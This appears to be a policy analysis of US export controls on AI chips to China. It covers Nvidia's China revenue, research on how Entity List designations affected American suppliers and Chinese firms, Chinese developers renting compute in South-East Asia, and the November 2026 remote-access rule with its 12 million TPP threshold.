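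China's plan for a world-leading chip industry dates from 2014, before the controls began. The Congressional Research Service adds that China restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies become more capable. By that account, Nvidia would eventually have lost its Chinese customers even without the controls.

The timing somewhat supports the reply. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about ten weeks before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. China's plan for self-reliance was already eleven years old, but Beijing was evidently still letting companies buy many American chips. A few months later, it was discouraging those purchases. In between, Washington had cut off the supply, restored it as part of a trade deal and asked for a share of the revenue. Chinese chips had also improved, but probably not enough in a few months to explain such a sharp change.

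If the controls did cause the policy, that is a good argument against the way Washington imposed them, but a weaker one for selling now. Beijing has seen the United States withdraw the H20 once, and a new licence would not prevent a later president, or a bill such as Mast's, from doing the same. Washington might win back some trust with many years of steady supply, but China would have the chips during that time.

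### Nvidia's revenue without China

Nvidia's chip sales to China have become small next to the rest of its business. This table compares its sales of the H20, and later of licensed Hopper chips, with its total data-centre revenue. It leaves out gaming cards.

| Quarter ending | Sales to China | Data-centre revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $39.1 billion | 11.8% |
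| October 2025 | about $0.05 billion | $51.2 billion | 0.1% |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $107.6 billion | 2.2% |

The 2026 data-centre figure comes from *【對華策略有變？】英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片 冇交代原因*, by the Hong Kong business channel Now財經. Nvidia would have sold another $2.5 billion of H20s in the first of these quarters if the US government had allowed it, raising China's share to about 17 per cent.

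Huang calls Nvidia's fall from 95 per cent of the Chinese market to almost nothing a disaster. The fall was disastrous for Nvidia's position in China, but the company's total sales doubled over the same period. Nvidia also forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no licensed Hopper sales to China.

Nvidia's research and development spending rose from about $4.0 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $4.7 billion in the one ending that October, even though H20 sales nearly vanished over the same period. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to pay for its research. The company earns $65 billion a quarter, so it is not short of money, though more money might still have bought more research.

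Nvidia is unusual, however, because customers elsewhere have been buying nearly everything it can supply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that a broader 2024 CSIS study, Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, found no harm to innovation across thirty companies. *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity*, an undergraduate thesis by Compton (2026), compared American chip makers that were more and less exposed to the October 2022 rule and found no significant effect on their research spending or on intangible assets such as patents. The thesis compared so few companies that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both studies also cover only the first years after the rule, and research budgets can take longer than that to adjust.

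### What happened to American suppliers

The best evidence of harm to American companies is the New York Fed study that put the loss in stock market value at $130 billion. The revised version, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two related lists.

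They began with share prices. For 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers, they calculated:

abnormal return = actual return − the return that general market movements would predict

Twenty days after the announcement, the suppliers' shares had lost an average of 2.5 per cent in this sense, most of it in the first few days. They had not clearly fallen in the ten days before the announcement, so the news seems to have caused the loss. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier, or roughly $130 billion across all 156.

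Next they compared each affected supplier with similar exporters to China, in the same industry and of about the same size, from three years before the listing to three years after:

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Cash flow | −20% of its average |
| Operating profit | −25% of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

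Bank records covering 331 companies showed that banks also cut term loans to affected suppliers, charged them higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods, but credit lines did not change.

The suppliers cut back in China more than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. They may have feared that those customers would pass goods on to a listed company or be listed themselves. Three years after a listing, the suppliers had not made up the loss elsewhere.

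The design is good at showing that listings hurt suppliers, because the listings came at different times and the comparison companies also sold to China. It is less reliable for measuring the size of the harm. For the main results on revenue and staff, the economists left out 17 of the 156 cases, in which a customer's first listing had not produced the largest fall in the supplier's share price. They did this to remove listings that hardly mattered to the supplier, but it could also exaggerate the average effect. They report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

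The study also concerns lists of named customers, while BIS's limits on AI chips apply to every buyer in China. Most of the data end in 2022, before the AI boom. A maker of ordinary components that loses Huawei may struggle to replace it, whereas Nvidia had other customers waiting. Capital spending held up, which suggests that suppliers did not expect permanent damage, though the study did not measure research spending.

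CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* replies to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's co-authors. It accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales, but argues that what matters is their position relative to foreign competitors. It sees a greater danger that foreign companies will sell China what American companies may not, and that China will then develop substitutes that displace American products worldwide. That standard is reasonable, but whether the controls meet it depends on allies. Huang also worries about Chinese competitors, but he thinks the controls help them.

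### What happened to Chinese companies

Several studies examine whether imposing controls made Chinese companies more inventive, but none covers a case in which Washington lifted a restriction. A company that has found a Chinese supplier may not drop it when the American one returns, so allowing sales would not necessarily reverse the effects these studies measured.

The cleanest comparison comes from an older rule, proposed by the US government in 2006, to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses. The government removed 18 of the categories before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods in the 18 removed categories. Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell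 by about 90 per cent relative to their earlier average, and imports from all countries by 55 per cent. The affected companies' research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent.

The result for the companies' Chinese suppliers matters most for Huawei, which as an AI chip maker supplies the companies that lost access to Nvidia. Suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361 per cent more patent applications related to those goods. They started from a low level, and the share of suppliers filing any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points, but the increase is in the direction Huang would predict.

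In choosing the 18 exempted goods, officials considered military value, the size of American sales and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere, so the goods that stayed on the list may also have been the ones Beijing most wanted to develop. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a company can file hundreds of them without being able to make the product at a competitive price. The continued fall in total imports does not show whether Chinese goods had replaced the foreign ones.

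In *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), the World Bank economists Cao, de Nicola and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about companies on the Entity List. They matched 182 listed companies with similar unlisted ones and found that, after being listed, the companies produced fewer patents, and those patents were cited less. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors.

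Both results can be right. The 2007 rule took away goods, which gave companies a reason to invent substitutes, while a listing also drove away research partners. A ban on selling Nvidia chips is closer to the 2007 rule. Cao and colleagues found a small increase in patents in fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues found about suppliers. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) cites other recent studies, which mostly find that listed companies did more research and filed more patents.

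Albertson and colleagues found that being listed cut a Chinese company's revenue by 58 per cent, its staff by 33 per cent and its assets by 36 per cent, compared with similar companies that BIS had not listed. Listing did not significantly affect solvency, so they conclude that it shrinks companies without usually putting them out of business.

These effects are large, but they come from 149 of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list, the ones with enough financial records. Each needed at least three years of data after its listing, which rules out most of the chip companies BIS listed in 2023 and 2024. It would also exclude a company that collapsed within a year or two, so the finding on solvency is less reassuring than it looks. The average company in the sample had about 640 employees and far fewer resources to survive on than Huawei has. The data also don't show whether a listed company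 had moved business to a new affiliate. If many did, part of the lost revenue went to another company in the same group.

Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies dropped American suppliers and added Chinese ones, while their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-American companies that already supplied them also earned more. Because the data are counts of supplier relationships, they show that listed companies found other suppliers, but not whether the replacement products were as good. They may have been for ordinary components, but the experience of 2026 suggests that they were not for HBM.

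*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) covers the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 more directly, comparing monthly exports of 32 types of chip-related goods from seven economies up to August 2024. The controls cut American chip exports to China by 21 per cent, while other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 per cent. If anything, China's chip production capacity grew.

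The 21 per cent is a poor measure of how many AI chips China lost, because customs categories are too broad to separate an AI chip from an ordinary processor, and a chip that TSMC ships to China for Nvidia counts as a Taiwanese export. The growth in capacity is also hard to attribute to the controls. Beijing was paying for new chip factories long before the controls began, and the imported machines equipped factories making all kinds of chips. Some of those factories would have been built even if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China throughout.

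## Can buyers rent the same computing power abroad?

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without importing them if another company installs them in, say, Malaysia and rents them out. Its engineers log in remotely and train a model much as they would on chips in China. Until 19 November 2026, American export controls restricted very little of this.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

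The export regulations mainly govern the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. A rented chip does not move, and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. In its opinions of 2009 and 2014, BIS therefore treated computing capacity supplied over a network as outside the regulations. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, it took a similar view of software that foreigners could run on an American server but not download. BIS wrote those opinions years before anyone trained large language models, but left them in place when it restricted AI chips in 2022.

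The export controls made it much easier for Chinese companies to rent AI chips abroad than to own them. By BIS's reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia has needed a licence to buy AI chips since November 2023. A Malaysian company didn't need one, and it could rent every chip it bought to the same Chinese company.

Some exceptions came from "catch-all" controls, which require a licence for almost any item if the supplier knows it will help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. *Commerce makes overseas data centers answer for who rents their advanced chips* (Robinson, 2026) cites lawyers at Baker McKenzie who say that BIS warned in 2025 that supplying computing power to Chinese companies for training models could trigger these controls.

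It was unclear whether BIS could go further without a new law. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a widespread belief that there was a gap in the agency's powers. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to close that gap, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. BIS issued its own rule in November without waiting for the bill to become law. According to McGuire, the defence bill now before Congress would make licensing of remote access compulsory, which would give the rule a stronger legal basis.

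### Who rents, and where

Chinese companies were renting restricted chips soon after the first controls. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company, used Nvidia's advanced A100 chip through third parties. It could do so even though BIS had put it on the Entity List in 2019, which stopped it from buying even ordinary American goods.

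Some of the best-documented purchases are small. In August 2024 Reuters examined public tenders and found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had paid about $28,000 through a Chinese intermediary for an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s.

The large rentals came later, mostly in South-East Asia. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers moved across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor, which had cheaper land and power. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), though much of that serves American and local customers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the computing power Malaysia could import, but BIS never enforced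 it.

Newspapers have since described several deals:

- **Malaysia, 2025.** *The Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown in with their training data and used about 300 rented servers.
- **Indonesia, 2025.** The *Journal* found that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that the telecoms company Indosat had bought for a data centre in Jakarta.
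- **Japan, 2025.** The *Financial Times* reported that Tencent had contracted for much of the capacity of 15,000 Blackwells belonging to the Japanese company Datasection.
- **Malaysia, 2026.** The *Journal* reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwells through a company called Aolani Cloud.

Nobody has shown that these deals broke American law. They involved chips that the administration refuses to sell to China, and the last two are too large to be experiments. The *Financial Times* also reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia, which is consistent with Asia Society's later conclusion that most Chinese frontier training took place abroad. By then the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not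 import chips.

### The limit of 12 million

Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to ship AI chips to any data centre abroad if the shipper knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule does not classify renting out computing power as an export.

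"Significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000, counted by adding up the TPP of the covered chips that those companies can use. For the H100 or H200:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

For the B300, the number is much smaller:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

A data centre could therefore rent at most two of Nvidia's 72-chip racks to Chinese customers without a licence. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which follow Blackwell, are even faster. At the 4-bit speeds Nvidia has announced, a single Rubin rack would be close to or over the limit. BIS would have to raise the limit to keep allowing the same number of chips.

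All four of those deals would now need a licence. If each server in the first deal held eight H100s, its chips came to about three times the limit. INF Tech's chips come to nearly eight times the limit, and ByteDance's planned chips to about 120 times.

A patient company could still train a good model of the 2024 generation under the limit. On 757 H800s, just below the limit, DeepSeek's main training run for V3 would have taken about five months instead of less than two. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations, roughly Cunningham's estimate for Meituan's LongCat 2.0, would take about 15 months, which is probably too long for a frontier developer.

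The rule doesn't seem to cover chips below the 2023 limits, because BIS counts only chips covered by 3A090 and the related codes. On a plain reading, a Malaysian data centre could rent out any number of H20s. The rule also doesn't seem to cover chips inside the United States. An American data centre that buys chips at home does not export them, so it could apparently rent them to a Chinese company without a licence under this rule. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of American computers over a network, wherever the machines are.

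### Existing customers and exempt uses

A data centre might buy chips to serve Malaysian customers and take on Chinese customers a year later. Even though the chips have not crossed a border, the operator then needs a licence, because the regulations treat a change in an item's use as a transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale. BIS has also removed the usual allowance for foreign-made goods that contain only a little American content.

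Data centres that exceeded the limit before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. An ordinary licence review can take longer than that, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline. The stated consequence is "future export restrictions", which could mean that an operator keeps its current chips but cannot buy more.

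BIS will review applications case by case, but it still presumes denial when a Chinese company's subsidiary wants to buy the chips, so renting remains legally easier than owning. BIS has not published any decisions, so it is too early to tell whether the difference will matter in practice.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. BIS thinks these do not pose the same threat. The exemption matters a great deal to companies like ByteDance, which run huge recommender systems alongside their language models, often on the same kinds of chip. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the exemption comes with reporting and due-diligence conditions. An operator would still find it hard to confirm that a customer was not also training a language model on the same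 machines.

### Five countries with a licence requirement of their own

BIS also now requires a licence for nearly all AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. It cites the risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States depends on monthly reports and covers only the licence requirement for the five countries. For example, an American cloud company in Johor that serves Malaysian banks can import chips without a licence, but shipments to it need one if it will rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

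Both requirements cover Malaysian and Singaporean companies, so they have to apply for a licence even if they turn away every Chinese customer. This is a strange incentive if the aim is to keep Chinese customers out, although a promise to exclude them might help a company's application.

### What a supplier has to know

The licence requirement for remote access depends on "knowledge". As Robinson explains, this includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials can infer it from evidence that a company ignored known facts or avoided learning them. BIS expects suppliers to collect each data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide them, BIS will presume that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

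This makes deliberate ignorance risky, but it is hard for a company that sells servers to find out who ultimately uses them. Nvidia might sell chips to a server maker, which sells servers to a Malaysian operator, which rents them to a cloud company with customers of its own. The operator knows more about the final users than anyone earlier in the chain, but it also has the most to lose by reporting them.

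The rule is also hard to apply to some intermediaries. It covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. In its introduction to the rule, BIS applies this to computing power for a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or provides the company with models. Robinson points out that these examples are not in the regulation itself. The rule clearly targets a Singapore consultancy that trains a model to order for Alibaba, but it is less clear how the rule treats a start-up that trains a model for general sale and later finds a Chinese buyer.

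Companies also have to work out which data centres BIS will count together. BIS treats sites as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even when the connection is only digital. This test is sensible for training, because sites working on one model have to be closely connected. It works less well for running models. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and run a separate copy of its model at each site, and the operators would have only the customer in common. The test has the same weakness for much of the reinforcement learning that developers now do, since separate sites can generate the model's attempts at tasks.

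The legal status of earlier deals is also uncertain, and Morrison Foerster considers several of BIS's assertions about it "contestable". If some of those deals already needed a licence, companies could face penalties for services that BIS's own opinions seemed to permit. But the view that they already needed one is hard to reconcile with the 90-day period, which gives existing operators time to get a licence as if the requirement were new.

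Operators could avoid the rule by installing chips it does not cover. In practice these would have to be Chinese, since the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to nearly every advanced chip that TSMC or Samsung makes. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. BIS had just warned that using Ascend chips could break American law. Huawei also cannot meet demand in China, so it will probably have few chips to spare for Johor soon. That could change if Huawei's output grows while the rule is still in force.

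### How governments and companies reacted

Malaysia has the most at stake of the five countries, and its government has neither rejected nor fully accepted the rule. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said on 18 November that operators should comply. His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially received the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he also asked Washington to explain how the rule applied to services for third parties.

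By 1 December Johari had told parliament that Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the rule and had asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips (*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, The News International, 2026). BIS will soon have many of those names from licence applications and monthly reports, but confidentiality rules may stop it from sharing them.

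The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Even if Malaysia welcomes Chinese investors, BIS still decides whether to license chips for them. BIS has also said it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing if a country tolerates evasion.

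Investors expected the rule to hurt, and shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian contractor that works on data centres, fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November (EconoTimes, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, 2026). Malaysian companies wanted clearer guidance on licensing (The Star, *Clearer US chip rules sought*, 2026). The Chinese government called the controls "economic coercion".

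President Trump added to the confusion on 20 November by telling reporters that the United States was not allowing data centres to go to other countries "because China will take all of them", and by promising "tremendous penalties". The rule does not forbid data centres abroad, and he said he had not briefed his own officials. BIS, unusually, credited the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

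### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia. American officials suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. Renting out a server that stayed in Malaysia was generally legal before the November rule, but sending the same server to China without a licence was not.

According to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company's sites with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) adds that Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers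 that passed through the country on their way to Malaysia.

No court has found that Megaspeed broke the law, and the joint statement refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". It does not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. Senior House Democrats have asked Commerce for records showing whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and why the case moved to the Justice Department.

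Reports of the sums involved vary. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information refers to more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. Both figures are well above the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026. Nobody outside the investigation can say how much of the money bought chips for rental and how much, if any, bought chips that ended up in China.

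### Rental beside licensed sales and smuggling

There is no good public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS did not quantify it when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The three reported Blackwell deals in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia total about 53,000 chips. If each chip has a TPP of about 40,000, the figure for the B200 in Nvidia's racks, together they equal roughly 135,000 H100s.

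| Channel | H100 equivalents | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales, approved | up to 976,000 | Nvidia and AMD approvals as of 11 May 2026 |
| Licensed sales, delivered | about 90,000 to 140,000 | Nvidia, one quarter to October 2026 |
| Smuggling | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI's estimate, all years to the end of 2025 |
| Rental | about 135,000 | Three reported deals, one of them only a plan |

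The rental figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because it includes only Blackwell deals that journalists uncovered. It could still be too high, since ByteDance's plan makes up two-thirds of it and Tencent had not contracted for all of the Japanese chips. Smuggling looks larger, but Epoch AI's figure for it covers several years and mostly older chips. The usual comparisons between countries also leave out rental. A Blackwell in Johor that ByteDance rents from a Malaysian company does not count as Chinese, whether Epoch AI counts by location or by owner, so Chinese developers have more computing power than China's share suggests.

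For a company like ByteDance, which could rent chips abroad, BIS's choice between approving and refusing H200s mainly affected where it did its computing and what it paid. ByteDance received about 10,000 H200s under American licences in 2026. It also planned to use Blackwell chips in Malaysia, which Washington would not license for China at all and which would have about nine times the total computing speed of those H200s.

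The exemptions and cut-down chips gave companies that can rent computing power abroad less than either side of the debate tends to assume. An H20 is worth much less to a developer who can rent a B300 abroad than to one who can't, such as a smaller company without the money for a large contract or one whose data must by law stay in China.

Renting gives Chinese customers less secure access to computing power than owning chips does. An operator can cut off a customer, and Washington can press it to do so, but neither can cut off access to a chip already in Shanghai. The Chinese military would also be unwise to run secret work on a foreign company's machines. Someone who mainly fears military use could therefore reasonably prefer letting Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia to selling them chips for use in China. But both options should worry anyone who mainly wants to slow Chinese frontier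 models, because training works equally well in either place.

Chinese developers will lose little under the November rule if BIS licenses most of the existing rental services by 17 February. If it refuses those licences, developers will want more licensed H200s, which Beijing has been reluctant to let into China, and more of them will buy smuggled chips.
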